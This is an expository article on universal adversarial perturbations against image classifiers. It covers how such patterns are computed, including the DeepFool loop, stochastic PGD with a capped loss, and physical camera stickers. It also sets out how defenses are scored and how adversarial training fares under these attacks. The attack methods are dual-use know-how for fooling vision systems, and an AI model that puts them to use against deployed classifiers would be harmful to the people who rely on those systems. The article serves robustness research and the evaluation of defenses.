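# Defenses against universal adversarial perturbations and how they fare when the attacker knows them

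## Universal perturbations, and the ways a defense can be tested

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, and someone who knows the network can make it return a wrong label by changing the picture's pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. Researchers call such a change an adversarial perturbation. In most of the literature, the attacker computes a new perturbation for each picture. A universal adversarial perturbation is one pattern that the attacker computes once and can add to any picture, and it makes the classifier mislabel most pictures. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found such patterns for every network they tried. Some defenses retrain the classifier, while others clean or screen its input. A defense's score depends heavily on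 what the attacker in the test knows about the defense.

### The definition

Write k(x) for the label that the classifier gives to image x. A pattern v is a universal perturbation if it meets two conditions:

‖v‖ ≤ ε, and P(k(x + v) ≠ k(x)) ≥ 1 − δ.

The first condition limits the size of the pattern to ε, called the budget (some papers write ξ). The double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring size. With the max-norm, written ℓ∞, the size of a pattern is its largest change to any single pixel value, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. With the ℓ2 norm, it is the square root of the sum of all squared changes, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot by changing the rest less. The second condition requires the fooling ratio, the share of images whose label changes when the attacker adds v, to reach some target 1 − δ.

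Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set the budget at 10 in the max-norm and 2,000 in ℓ2, each roughly 4% of the size of an average image. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) gives the max-norm budget of 10 as the popular choice. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a pattern within that budget changed the label of 93.3% of unseen images for CaffeNet, an early and fairly small network, and 84.0% for the much deeper ResNet-152. Running the same algorithm on the same images in a different order gives a pattern with almost no correlation to the previous one, so there are many such patterns, and it would be hard to list and block them all.

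Universal and per-image attacks differ in the order of two operations, averaging over images and maximizing over perturbations. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, express this using the loss L, which grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. A per-image attacker picks the worst perturbation for each image, so the damage is the average of the worst-case losses, E[max L]. A universal attacker must choose one perturbation before seeing the images, so the damage is the highest average loss that a single perturbation can cause, max E[L]. This restriction weakens the attack, and attackers usually compensate by allowing larger perturbations. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, note that on ImageNet a per-image perturbation of size 2 is often enough to do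 considerable damage, while published universal perturbations use size 10.

### Why an attacker would want one

A per-image attack requires the image, access to the network (or a good substitute for it), and time to compute. An attacker computes a universal pattern in advance, which leaves almost no computation for the moment of attack, as Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2020) note in their survey, *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*. The attacker also needs little data. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used only 500 images, fewer than one for each ImageNet class, to build a pattern that changed more than 30% of the labels GoogLeNet assigned.

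It also suits physical attacks, because anything stuck to the camera appears in every frame. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, printed small colored dots on transparent film and put the film over a lens, where each dot becomes a faint blur. They first photographed 50 such dots to learn what blurs a real sticker can produce, then searched for the best positions and colors of up to ten dots. On real video, averaged over five pairs of true and target classes, the classifier returned the target label 52% of the time and the correct one 27% of the time. These stickers make the threat believable, though they differ from the patterns in most defense papers: the dots blend with the image instead of adding to it, no norm limits them, and each sticker targets one class of object. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) puts plain stickers on street signs instead, in the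 same position on every sign, with no calculation for the particular sign.

### How attackers compute perturbations, and how PGD training works

The standard per-image attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference method. The attacker starts from a random point within the budget, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels (which gives, for each pixel, the direction that raises the loss), and moves every pixel a small fixed step α that way. If the total change now exceeds the budget, the attacker clips it back. Then the cycle repeats:

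x ← clip(x + α · sign(∇L)).

The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single such step of full size. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence was empirical, and they allowed that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

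PGD adversarial training fits a network to images perturbed by PGD. At each step, the trainer runs PGD on a batch of images against the current network, then updates the weights so that the network labels the perturbed images correctly. The trainer computes new perturbations for each batch because the weights have changed. Formally, the trainer minimizes, over the weights, the average worst-case loss within the budget. For CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2 with a budget of 8. The resulting network labeled 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% of images under a 20-step PGD attack. With ordinary training, the same architecture labeled 95.2% of clean images correctly, so adversarial training made the network more robust but less accurate on clean images. It also takes more computing time because each weight update requires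 a full PGD attack.

Most defense tests generate universal patterns with one of two algorithms. The original, from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, is a loop around DeepFool, a per-image attack that treats the boundary between labels as locally flat and looks for the shortest way across it. The loop starts with an empty pattern v and goes through the images one at a time. Whenever v fails to change an image's label, DeepFool finds the smallest extra push that would change it, and the loop adds that push to v and projects v back inside the budget. It repeats passes over the images until the fooling ratio on this working set reaches the target. The resulting pattern is not necessarily the smallest or most damaging one, and Shafahi and colleagues point out that the loop is not guaranteed to reach the target.

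Stochastic PGD drops the inner search. The attacker adds one shared perturbation to a batch of images, averages the loss, takes a gradient step that raises the average, clips the perturbation to the budget, and repeats with the next batch. Shafahi and colleagues ran both methods for ten passes over the same 5,000 ImageNet images. On Inception-V1, which labels 69.7% of clean validation images correctly, the DeepFool loop reduced accuracy to 40.7% in 9,856 seconds, and the gradient method reduced it to 19.8% in 482 seconds. On VGG-16, accuracy fell to 36.0% with the DeepFool loop and 22.5% with the gradient method. So a defense that holds against the DeepFool loop has withstood the weaker of the two attacks, at least at this amount of computing.

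An attacker who maximizes the average loss over many images can end up with a pattern that fools only a few of them, a problem that per-image attacks do not have. This can happen because the usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, so it has no upper limit. Suppose there are ten images and two candidate patterns. Pattern A lowers the correct label's probability to one in a billion on one image and leaves it at 0.9 on the other nine, for an average loss of about 2.17. Pattern B lowers it to 0.2 on all ten, where some other label will usually win, for an average of 1.61. The attacker therefore picks A and fools a single image. Mummadi and colleagues describe this as a winner-takes-all tendency, and they cap each image's loss at −log 0.2 so that pushing the probability below 0.2 does not raise the average any further.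 With the cap, A's average loss drops to about 0.26 while B's stays at 1.61, so the attacker picks B.

Shafahi and colleagues independently developed the same technique, though with a far looser cap. In their test on Inception-V3, a cap of 9, which corresponds to a correct-label probability of about one in 8,000, gave a stronger attack than no cap at all. A tester who omits the cap may therefore be judging a defense against a weak attack without noticing.

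### What the measures hide

The simplest measure is accuracy under attack, the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly after the attacker adds the pattern. It should be reported alongside accuracy on unmodified images, since a defense can raise one while lowering the other.

The fooling ratio counts every changed label, including those that change from wrong to right, which is why Shafahi and colleagues prefer accuracy. The effect is sizable on weaker networks. CaffeNet labels 56.4% of clean ImageNet images correctly, so a pattern with a fooling ratio of 80% against it must be changing labels that were already wrong on at least 23.6% of all images. The attacker gains little or nothing from those changes.

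Restoration accuracy goes wrong in the other direction. Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2017), in *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, introduced it along with the first defense built specifically for universal patterns. They perturb about half of the test images at random, leave the others clean, measure accuracy on the mixture, and divide by the undefended network's clean accuracy. Their reasoning is sensible: in practice nobody knows which images carry a pattern, and a defense that damages clean images ought to lose points for it. But the clean half props up the score. Borkar, Heide and Karam (2019), in *Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration*, report that CaffeNet with no defense falls from 56.4% to 10.9% under attack. Its restoration accuracy should then be

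((0.564 + 0.109) / 2) / 0.564 ≈ 0.597,

and the 0.596 in their results agrees. A network that has lost four fifths of its accuracy scores nearly 0.6. If it failed on every perturbed image it would still score 0.5, and with the budget raised to 25 the undefended CaffeNet does sink to 0.519.

If a defense does not affect clean images, doubling the restoration accuracy and subtracting one gives accuracy under attack as a fraction of clean accuracy. A restoration accuracy of 0.80 then means that the model keeps 60% of its clean accuracy on perturbed images.

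Images that change from wrong to right also inflate this score. Akhtar and colleagues ran a stricter test that excludes them by using only images the network labels correctly when clean. For GoogLeNet under ℓ2 patterns, restoration dropped from 97.0% to 92.4%.

Mummadi and colleagues instead search for the smallest budget at which a single pattern makes the network misclassify 75% of images. For an undefended CIFAR-10 network, they found a budget of 14.9. A budget found this way is an upper bound on robustness, since a better attack might succeed with a smaller one.

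### Kinds of evidence

Proof is the strongest test of a defense. A certificate establishes that no perturbation within a stated norm budget can push accuracy below a stated value, whatever algorithm the attacker uses. It does not cover larger budgets or attacks that the norm does not bound, such as translucent dots on a lens, and the guaranteed accuracy may be far below the accuracy that remains under any real attack. Other theorems relate one kind of robustness to another without quantifying either for a particular network.

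In a training experiment, researchers train a network to resist perturbations, then attack the finished network with newly computed ones. The defense is in the network's weights, so the attacker automatically targets the defended system. However, the attack may not have been strong enough. For example, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 50.0% accuracy against seven PGD steps and 45.8% against twenty.

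Defenses added to an existing network are commonly evaluated with a fixed-perturbation test, which computes patterns on the undefended network and then checks whether the defense neutralizes them. Akhtar and colleagues computed 25 patterns for each network and norm, trained on 20 of them (plus synthetic mixtures), and tested on the other five. They kept the patterns nearly uncorrelated so that the defense could not pass by memorizing, but all 25 came from one algorithm. *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) tested the same defense against patterns from a different method and found that it performed very poorly, worse than several simple image transformations. A good result in a fixed-perturbation test is evidence that a defense works against an attacker who has a stored pattern and doesn't know the defense exists, but it shows little about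 other attackers.

A transfer test uses patterns computed on another network, which is realistic when the attacker cannot access the target, but the attack is usually weaker. Mądry and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with seven-step PGD. Its accuracy was 50.0% when they computed the attack on the network itself, 64.2% when they used an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when they used a copy that had only had ordinary training. Universal patterns also weaken when transferred. Borkar and colleagues found that the undefended ResNet-152 had 27.0% accuracy under its own pattern but at least 62.6% under patterns from four other networks. A transfer result should therefore be reported with the undefended network's score, so that the effect of the mismatch between networks is not credited to the defense.

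In an adaptive attack, the attacker has access to the network, the defense, and gradients through both together. Akhtar and colleagues conceded in a footnote that their cleaning network and the classifier behind it form a single differentiable network, which is open to stronger attacks if the cleaning network is not kept secret. They expected their detector to catch these stronger perturbations. Mummadi and colleagues regard the assumption of an unaware attacker as a more serious flaw in add-on defenses than the extra computation they require. A successful adaptive attack shows that the defense fails at that budget, because the attacker can produce the pattern. If the attack fails, the defense may be sound, but the attacker may also have stopped too early, left the loss uncapped, or been hindered by a processing step, such as image compression, that provides no useful gradient.

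## Theory: what robustness to per-image attacks implies for universal ones

A network that withstands every per-image attack within some budget also withstands every universal perturbation within that budget, because an attacker who can pick a new perturbation for each image can also pick the same one every time. The reverse does not hold, and the guarantee depends on conditions that real tests often don't meet.

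Mummadi and colleagues state the relation in terms of three risks, each the network's average loss under given conditions. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) had already defined the expected and adversarial risks in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, and Mummadi and colleagues added the universal risk.

### Three risks and their order

Let S be the set of perturbations the attacker may use, for example all patterns that change no pixel value by more than 8. For an image x with correct label y, the risks are:

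expected risk = E[L(x, y)]

universal risk = max over v in S of E[L(x + v, y)]

adversarial risk = E[max over v in S of L(x + v, y)]

E is the average over the images the network will receive, so the expected risk is the average loss on clean images. The other two risks, from the previous section, are max E[L], the average loss under a universal attack, and E[max L], the average loss under a per-image attack. If L is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, each risk is an error rate.

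Provided that S contains the zero perturbation,

expected risk ≤ universal risk ≤ adversarial risk.

The universal risk is at least the expected risk because the attacker can choose v = 0, which leaves every image unchanged and makes the average loss equal to the expected risk. The universal risk is also at most the adversarial risk. For any pattern v in S, the loss on each image is at most the loss under the worst perturbation for that image, so the average loss under v is at most the adversarial risk. This holds for every v in S, including the most damaging one, whose average loss is the universal risk.

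The proof assumes nothing about the network, the norm or the loss. It needs the zero perturbation only for the comparison with clean images.

PGD training minimizes cross-entropy, and a low cross-entropy also limits the error rate. A network that mislabels an image gives the correct label a probability of at most one half, so its loss on that image is at least −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If the adversarial risk in cross-entropy is 0.2, no universal pattern in S can cause errors on more than 0.2/0.69, or 29%, of images.

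### Four images and a linear classifier

A two-class linear classifier labels an image x by the sign of the score w·x + b. Adding a perturbation v shifts the score by w·v for every image. With a max-norm budget ε, the largest possible shift is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Suppose this maximum is 2, and the classifier labels four images correctly, with scores +1, +3, −1 and −3.

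| Clean score | After the worst shift for that image | After a common shift of −2 | After a common shift of +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 (wrong) | −1 (wrong) | +3 |
| +3 | +1 | +1 | +5 |
| −1 | +1 (wrong) | −3 | +1 (wrong) |
| −3 | −1 | −5 | −1 |
| Error rate | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A per-image attacker pushes the positive scores down and the negative ones up, which flips two of the four labels. A universal attacker has to push all four scores the same way. Any downward shift that flips the score of +1 moves the score of −1 further from the boundary, so no common shift within the budget flips more than one label. The expected risk is 0, the universal risk is 0.25 and the adversarial risk is 0.5.

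Many trainers mix clean and perturbed images, which means they minimize σ times the adversarial risk plus 1 − σ times the expected risk. This sum is an upper limit on the universal risk when σ = 1 and a lower limit when σ = 0, which is ordinary training. Mummadi and colleagues note that a mixture does not directly optimize the universal risk. In the example, σ = 0.3 gives 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, which is below the universal risk of 0.25, so the mixed objective is not a guaranteed upper limit on the universal risk.

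The gap between universal and adversarial risk depends on whether different images are weak in the same direction. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, observe that one pattern can fool only half the points of a linear classifier with two balanced classes. In the example, a per-image attacker could flip all four labels with a shift of 4, but a universal attacker could still flip only two.

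The gap between per-image and universal attacks can be much wider. Suppose each of n images changes label only when the perturbation reaches length 1 along that image's own direction, and these directions are all at right angles. With an ℓ2 budget of 1, a per-image attacker fools all n images, while a universal attacker fools only one and would need a length of √n to fool them all. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues prove a related result for classifiers whose boundaries are locally flat. If the shortest perturbations that take each image across the boundary lie close to an m-dimensional subspace, then there is a pattern with length proportional to √m that changes the label of most images when either added or subtracted. Random noise would need a length that grows with √d, where d is the number of pixel values and is usually far larger than m.

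For deep networks, they found m too large for this result to explain how small universal perturbations are in practice. They attribute the rest to directions, shared by many images, along which the boundary curves around the image, so that a short step crosses it. Images in undefended networks therefore share many weaknesses, and having to use one perturbation for all of them weakens an attack less than the right-angle example suggests.

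Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, derive a series of bounds between the universal risk and the per-image worst case. They let the attacker choose a separate perturbation for each image, but only from perturbations that would each fool at least k images. Raising k excludes perturbations that fool only a few images, which brings the bound closer to the universal risk. The bound is valid as long as k does not exceed the number of images that the worst universal perturbation fools. They derive these bounds because they consider the per-image worst case overly conservative when an attacker cannot compute perturbations in real time, and training against it lowers clean accuracy. Mummadi and colleagues get intermediate bounds by making small groups of images share a perturbation.

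### When the guarantee lapses

The ordering applies only when both attackers draw on the same set S, so it gives no guarantee against a universal attacker with a larger budget. If per-image attacks on the four images are limited to a shift of 0.5, no label flips and the adversarial risk is 0, but a universal attacker with a shift of 2 still flips one label. This mismatch is normal on ImageNet. Shafahi and colleagues wrote that no ImageNet model could resist untargeted per-image perturbations at the usual universal budget of 10, so universal robustness at that size could not be inferred from per-image robustness. On CIFAR-10, they could compare the two kinds of robustness at a budget of 8.

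Robustness within a max-norm budget of 10 also does not imply robustness within the ℓ2 budget of 2,000 common in tests of universal perturbations, or vice versa. The ℓ2 budget lets the attacker change some pixels by far more than 10. In the other direction, a color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a pattern that changes each of them by 10 has an ℓ2 size of 10 × √150,528, or about 3,880, which is nearly twice the ℓ2 budget. Full robustness up to 2,000 in ℓ2 would cover max-norm patterns only up to about 5.2.

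The second weakness is that nobody can compute the adversarial risk of a large network exactly. Trainers and testers instead use the loss that a particular attack achieves, which Uesato and colleagues point out can only underestimate the true risk. They call the gap the network's obscurity to that attack and show that it can be very large. PixelDefend, a defense that cleans the input before classification, had 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in its original style of test but less than 10% under their stronger attack. They found no similar drop for the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. However, that network's accuracy under universal attacks is only guaranteed to be at least its accuracy under the best possible per-image attack, which may be lower than the 45.8% measured under 20-step PGD.

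When the per-image attack is weak, measured results can appear to violate the ordering. Shafahi and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network trained on the single-step fast gradient sign method. It kept 95.2% accuracy under that attack but only 51.0% under a universal perturbation. Under 20-step PGD, accuracy was 0.0%, which restores the expected order. The 95.2% figure was already suspect because the network labeled only 91.4% of clean images correctly. Adversarial risk is never below expected risk, so an attack that leaves accuracy higher than on clean images cannot be finding the worst perturbations.

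Finally, the risks are averages over images the network will meet, while training lowers the average over images it has already seen. The difference is large for per-image robustness. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) found that error under attack on test images was higher at the end of training than at its best point during training, by 8.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 22.8 points on ImageNet. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) also found that robustness on CIFAR-10 training images keeps improving while robustness on test images gets worse. The effect is mild at a budget of 2 and more severe at larger budgets such as 8, so training to cover the large budgets of universal attacks risks more overfitting. When per-image robustness on test images falls, accuracy under universal attack does not necessarily fall, but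 its guaranteed minimum does.

### Why the converse fails

Low universal risk does not usefully limit adversarial risk, as the right-angle example shows. Shafahi and colleagues found the same gap in a CIFAR-10 network trained against universal perturbations, which kept 91.8% accuracy under universal attack but 17.2% under per-image PGD. Xu and Singh warn that a defense aimed only at universal perturbations could give a false sense of security wherever per-image attacks are feasible.

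Mummadi and colleagues found that one network can be more robust than another to per-image attacks but less robust to universal ones. They compared a network trained with ordinary PGD adversarial training to one trained with shared adversarial training, which computes each perturbation for a small group of images. The two did about equally well on clean images from Cityscapes, a set of street photographs in which the network labels every pixel. The attacker tried to make the network output the labels of one fixed street scene, whatever the photograph showed, and succeeded once 95% of the pixel labels matched. The smallest successful per-image budget they found was 11 for the PGD-trained network and 5.9 for the other. For universal perturbations, the figures were 62.5 and 111.7. All four figures are upper limits on the budget an attacker needs.

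Their proposed explanation is that a per-image attacker can both add structure from the target scene and weaken structure already in the picture. A universal attacker can't cancel the edges in a future photograph without knowing where they will be, so it can only add structure, which it does more strongly. Training on shared perturbations would then make a network more resistant to added structure but leave it exposed to erasure, which fits the Cityscapes figures.

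Mummadi and colleagues support this with a picture showing both kinds of perturbation, computed for the same photograph and target scene on the network with shared adversarial training. The per-image perturbation adds vegetation on the left and fades the edges of the topmost windowsills, while the universal one overlays stronger patterns of the target scene. They call this a possible explanation and do not measure how much of either attack's success comes from adding and how much from erasing.

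Other papers give good support to the claim that universal perturbations add structure. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (2017) found local structure in them resembling the target scene. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021), Park, Wei and colleagues cut random patches from universal patterns aimed at a chosen class. A person could most easily recognize that class in the patches that worked best on their own. The resemblance grew as they computed a pattern over more images, and became obvious at around 64. Per-image perturbations showed no recognizable parts, and they stopped working when Park and colleagues shifted them by more than eight pixels. We would expect this of perturbations fitted to details at particular places in the image, but it doesn't show that they erase those details.

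There is less evidence for the erasing half. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (*Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, 2020) compared an undefended network's class scores for a perturbed image with its scores for the image alone and the perturbation alone. With a universal pattern aimed at the class "sea lion", the perturbed image's scores followed the pattern's and had almost no correlation with the clean image's. With a per-image perturbation, the scores stayed closer to the clean image's, and the network responded to the perturbation alone as it would to noise. They conclude that a per-image perturbation works only in combination with its image, whose features it corrupts more than random noise does.

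The same experiment complicates the claim that a universal pattern cannot erase an image's features. The pattern cannot selectively remove a particular windowsill, but a strong enough pattern drowns the windowsill out, so the network no longer responds to it at all. Also, both this study and Park and colleagues' study examined undefended networks, whereas the explanation concerns hardened ones.

The converse can also fail where this explanation doesn't apply. The four-image classifier has no scenes or edges to add or erase, and its universal and adversarial risks differ only because its images need opposite shifts. Some of the gap in real networks may come from the same conflict.

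## Experiments: how networks trained only against per-image attacks fare

PGD adversarial training makes a network much more robust to universal perturbations than the ordering of risks guarantees. The clearest measurement comes from Shafahi and colleagues, who attacked three CIFAR-10 networks with a max-norm budget of 8. One network was trained normally, one on examples from the single-step fast gradient sign method, and one on examples from seven-step PGD. They used a stochastic gradient attack to compute new universal perturbations for each network.

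| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under universal attack | Share of clean accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% | 10% |
| Single-step | 91.42% | 51.0% | 56% |
| Seven-step PGD | 87.25% | 86.1% | 99% |

The PGD-trained network from Mądry and colleagues keeps 86.1% accuracy under the universal attack, 40 points above its 45.8% under per-image PGD with the same budget. The ordering of risks could guarantee only 45.8% under the universal attack. The per-image result is also a reason to trust the universal one. Per-image PGD uses the network's gradients to make about half of its answers wrong, so useless gradients are unlikely to explain why the universal attack fails.

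PGD training raises the error rate on clean images from 4.8% to 12.75%. If every mistake counts the same, the PGD-trained network labels more images correctly overall only when more than about 9% of incoming images carry a universal pattern. Shafahi and colleagues say PGD training takes about four times as much computation as their own universal training, which takes twice as long as ordinary training.

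### Why single-step training is weaker

The fast gradient sign method uses only one gradient, computed at the clean image, so a network can lower its loss on the examples the method produces without becoming robust. The network can make the loss almost flat right around each clean image, so that this gradient does little to locate the perturbations within the budget that still cause high loss. Shafahi and colleagues mention these very small gradients and a known workaround, taking a random step away from the image before computing the gradient.

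A universal attacker takes such a step automatically, because the first update to the shared pattern moves every image away from its clean position and all later gradients are computed from there. The attacker also takes many small steps and can correct a bad early direction. This probably explains why the single-step network loses 40 points to a universal attack, though Shafahi and colleagues did not test the mechanism separately. Single-step training still protects the network far better than ordinary training does, and it takes about a quarter of the compute of PGD training.

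### Training at small budgets, attacking at large ones

The ordering of risks gives no guarantee against a universal attacker whose budget exceeds the training budget, but Mummadi and colleagues measured what happens in practice. They fine-tuned normally trained networks on per-image PGD examples with budgets from 2 to 26, then searched for the smallest universal budget that causes an error rate of 75%. For the results below, they trained the CIFAR-10 networks with a weight of 0.9 on the adversarial loss and 0.1 on the clean loss, and the ImageNet networks on perturbed images alone, using 200 of the 1,000 classes.

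| Per-image training budget | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | CIFAR-10: smallest universal budget found | ImageNet subset: clean accuracy | ImageNet subset: smallest universal budget found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.25% | 14.9 | 77.57% | 8.4 |
| 2 | 91.45% | 32.9 | 74.83% | 20.2 |
| 4 | 88.54% | 38.9 | 71.84% | 23.9 |
| 8 | 82.97% | 50.6 | 66.72% | 28.9 |
| 14 | 76.35% | 58.3 | 60.38% | 30.1 |
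| 26 | 68.20% | 59.8 | 55.19% | 32.4 |

Training against per-image perturbations of size 2 more than doubles the universal budget an attacker needs, and it lowers clean accuracy by only 1.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.7 on the ImageNet subset. Robustness to small per-image perturbations therefore carries over to much larger universal ones, although no theorem guarantees this. Raising the training budget further brings smaller returns. On the ImageNet subset, going from a training budget of 8 to 26 lowers clean accuracy by another 11.5 points and adds only 3.5 to the universal budget. Someone who cares only about universal perturbations would do better to train at a small budget.

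Individual entries are noisy, and all of them are upper limits on the true minimum budget. The CIFAR-10 tests used 512 images. With equal weight on clean and perturbed images, raising the CIFAR-10 training budget from 22 to 26 lowered the universal budget found from 93.3 to 63.8, which is hard to believe. With the same weighting on the ImageNet subset, a network trained at 10 was both less accurate and easier to attack than one trained at 2. The ImageNet search ran only 20 attack steps per attempt, compared with 200 on CIFAR-10, so its figures are probably further above the true minimum.

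Mummadi and colleagues designed shared adversarial training to defend against universal perturbations, but on CIFAR-10 ordinary adversarial training, which uses only per-image attacks, nearly matched it. They estimate that at equal clean accuracy, an attacker needs a budget only about 5 smaller against the ordinary method, and they call its effectiveness surprising. At roughly 90% clean accuracy, the smallest budgets at which they found a successful universal perturbation were 38.1 for ordinary adversarial training and 44.1 for the shared version, compared with 14.9 for the undefended network. Ordinary adversarial training therefore achieved about four fifths of the shared version's improvement.

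The shortfall is much larger on the Cityscapes street photographs. Clean performance there is measured by intersection-over-union, the overlap between the predicted and true areas of each class divided by the area the two cover together. The undefended network scored 49.3%, and Mummadi and colleagues chose training settings that brought both hardened networks to about 45%. An untargeted universal attack needed a budget of 8.5 to make the undefended network mislabel 95% of pixels. Ordinary adversarial training raised this to 25 and shared training to 47.8. Ordinary adversarial training also roughly tripled the budget for the targeted attack, from 19.9 on the undefended network. It may have fallen short of shared training partly because it reached the chosen clean performance at a training budget of only 8, while shared training reached it at 30.

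On the ImageNet subset, an undefended network gives nearly every perturbed image the same wrong label, even when the attacker isn't targeting a particular label. Adversarially trained networks spread their errors over many more classes. The perturbations that fool them are also large enough to see, so the attacker loses much of the advantage of stealth.

### Why restoration scores on ImageNet look poor

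Borkar and colleagues tested two publicly released, adversarially trained ResNet-152 networks on all ImageNet classes. One used adversarial training alone, and the other added feature denoising, which inserts blocks that smooth the network's internal features. Against patterns of size 10 computed on the undefended ResNet-152, the first network had a restoration accuracy of 0.778 and the second 0.819. The undefended network scored 0.670, and Borkar and colleagues' own defense, which repairs selected internal features, scored 0.982. Adversarial training therefore seems to recover only a modest part of the accuracy lost to the attack.

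Training on per-image attacks lowered accuracy on clean images, which changes that interpretation. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) trained a plain and a denoising ResNet-152 on per-image PGD examples with a budget of 16, using 30 attack steps per update and no clean images. The plain network labeled 62.32% of clean images correctly, compared with 78.91% after ordinary training, and the denoising network labeled 65.30% correctly, compared with 79.08%. Borkar and colleagues credit the plain network to the general method of Mądry and colleagues, but its scores are close to those of the plain ResNet-152 trained by Xie and colleagues.

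Restoration accuracy divides by the undefended network's clean accuracy, here 79%. If a universal pattern had no effect whatever on the hardened networks, their scores would be

plain: 0.6232 / 0.79 ≈ 0.789

denoising: 0.6530 / 0.79 ≈ 0.827.

The measured scores are within about 0.01 of these ceilings. They fall short of a perfect score almost entirely because adversarial training had already lowered accuracy on clean images. The restoration scores imply accuracies of about 60.6% and 64.1% on perturbed images, so the patterns lowered each network's accuracy by less than two percentage points.

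The hardened networks' scores also hardly change with the attack. Across five kinds of universal attack, the plain network scored between 0.775 and 0.778 and the denoising network between 0.813 and 0.819, while the undefended network ranged from 0.640 to 0.726. If the patterns caused much of the damage to the hardened networks, we would expect stronger patterns to cause noticeably more.

These patterns came from a different, undefended network, so Borkar and colleagues also ran stochastic PGD directly on the hardened networks, again with a budget of 10. The plain hardened network kept 63.5% accuracy and the denoising network 64.1%, while the undefended ResNet-152 fell to 27.0%. The denoising network's accuracy was 1.2 points below the clean accuracy that Xie and colleagues report for it.

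The plain network's 63.5% is harder to interpret because it is higher than the 62.32% reported for clean images. It is also higher than the 61.5% average accuracy over clean and perturbed images that the network's restoration score implies. An attack computed on the network itself should not leave it more accurate than that average. The two tests probably differed in their images or processing, or the direct attack was ineffective. The two-point discrepancy is too small to change the conclusion that universal patterns do little to this network, but it is about as large as the damage being measured, so the exact loss is uncertain.

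The hardened networks might lose somewhat more accuracy to a stronger attack, which is another reason not to treat the direct attack as a worst case. With the same budget, Shafahi and colleagues' stochastic gradient attack reduced the accuracy of an undefended ResNet-152 from 76.8% to 16.4%, lower than the 27.0% that Borkar and colleagues obtained.

Plain adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by more than 16 points and took about 52 hours on 128 GPUs. By the same calculation as for CIFAR-10, using the accuracies under stored patterns, the resulting network classifies more images correctly than the undefended one only when at least about a third of images carry a pattern. Much of the accuracy loss probably comes from the training budget of 16, which Xie and colleagues chose with per-image attacks in mind. Mummadi and colleagues trained with a budget of 4 on an ImageNet subset and lost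 less than 6 points, yet still nearly tripled the budget an attacker needed for a universal perturbation. Their subset has fewer classes and their architecture is different, so the comparison doesn't show exactly how much accuracy the smaller training budget preserves.

### Per-image robustness on ImageNet at universal budgets

The results of Xie and colleagues appear to contradict Shafahi and colleagues' claim that no ImageNet network could resist untargeted per-image attacks at a budget of 10. At a budget of 16, Xie and colleagues' plain network kept 52.5% accuracy under ten PGD steps and 39.2% under 2,000. Their denoising network kept 55.7% and 42.6%, and by the end of the 2,000 steps, further steps were lowering accuracy only slightly.

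However, these attacks were targeted. For each image, the attacker picked one of the other classes at random and tried to make the network output that class, which is usually harder than causing any mistake. If the image shows a terrier, an untargeted attack succeeds when the network outputs a similar breed, whereas a targeted attack may require it to output "teapot". A network can therefore do well in this test and still fail the untargeted one, so the figures do not refute the claim. But they show that ImageNet networks of the time could have substantial resistance to one kind of per-image attack at a budget above 10. The claim describes the networks available in 2018 and does not indicate what later ones can withstand.

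The networks that lost about 23 points to targeted per-image attacks of size 16 lost only a point or two to universal patterns of size 10. The smaller size explains some of this difference, but a similar gap appears on CIFAR-10 when both attacks are the same size.

### Stronger universal attacks

Universal attacks have improved since these experiments. In *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) make the network harder to fool before each update to the pattern. They slightly adjust the network's weights, and then the images, so that the network labels the images more confidently. With a budget of 10 and 10,000 images, their attack changed 92.9% of an undefended ResNet-152's labels, compared with 90.3% for stochastic PGD. With 500 images, their attack changed 83.9% and stochastic PGD changed 18.9%.

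Stochastic PGD is therefore nearly as strong as the newer attack when it has many images, at least on this undefended network, but it is a very poor test of robustness when it has few. Shafahi et al. and Mummadi et al. both used 5,000 images for their CIFAR-10 attacks, so a shortage of data probably does not explain how well PGD-trained networks withstood them.

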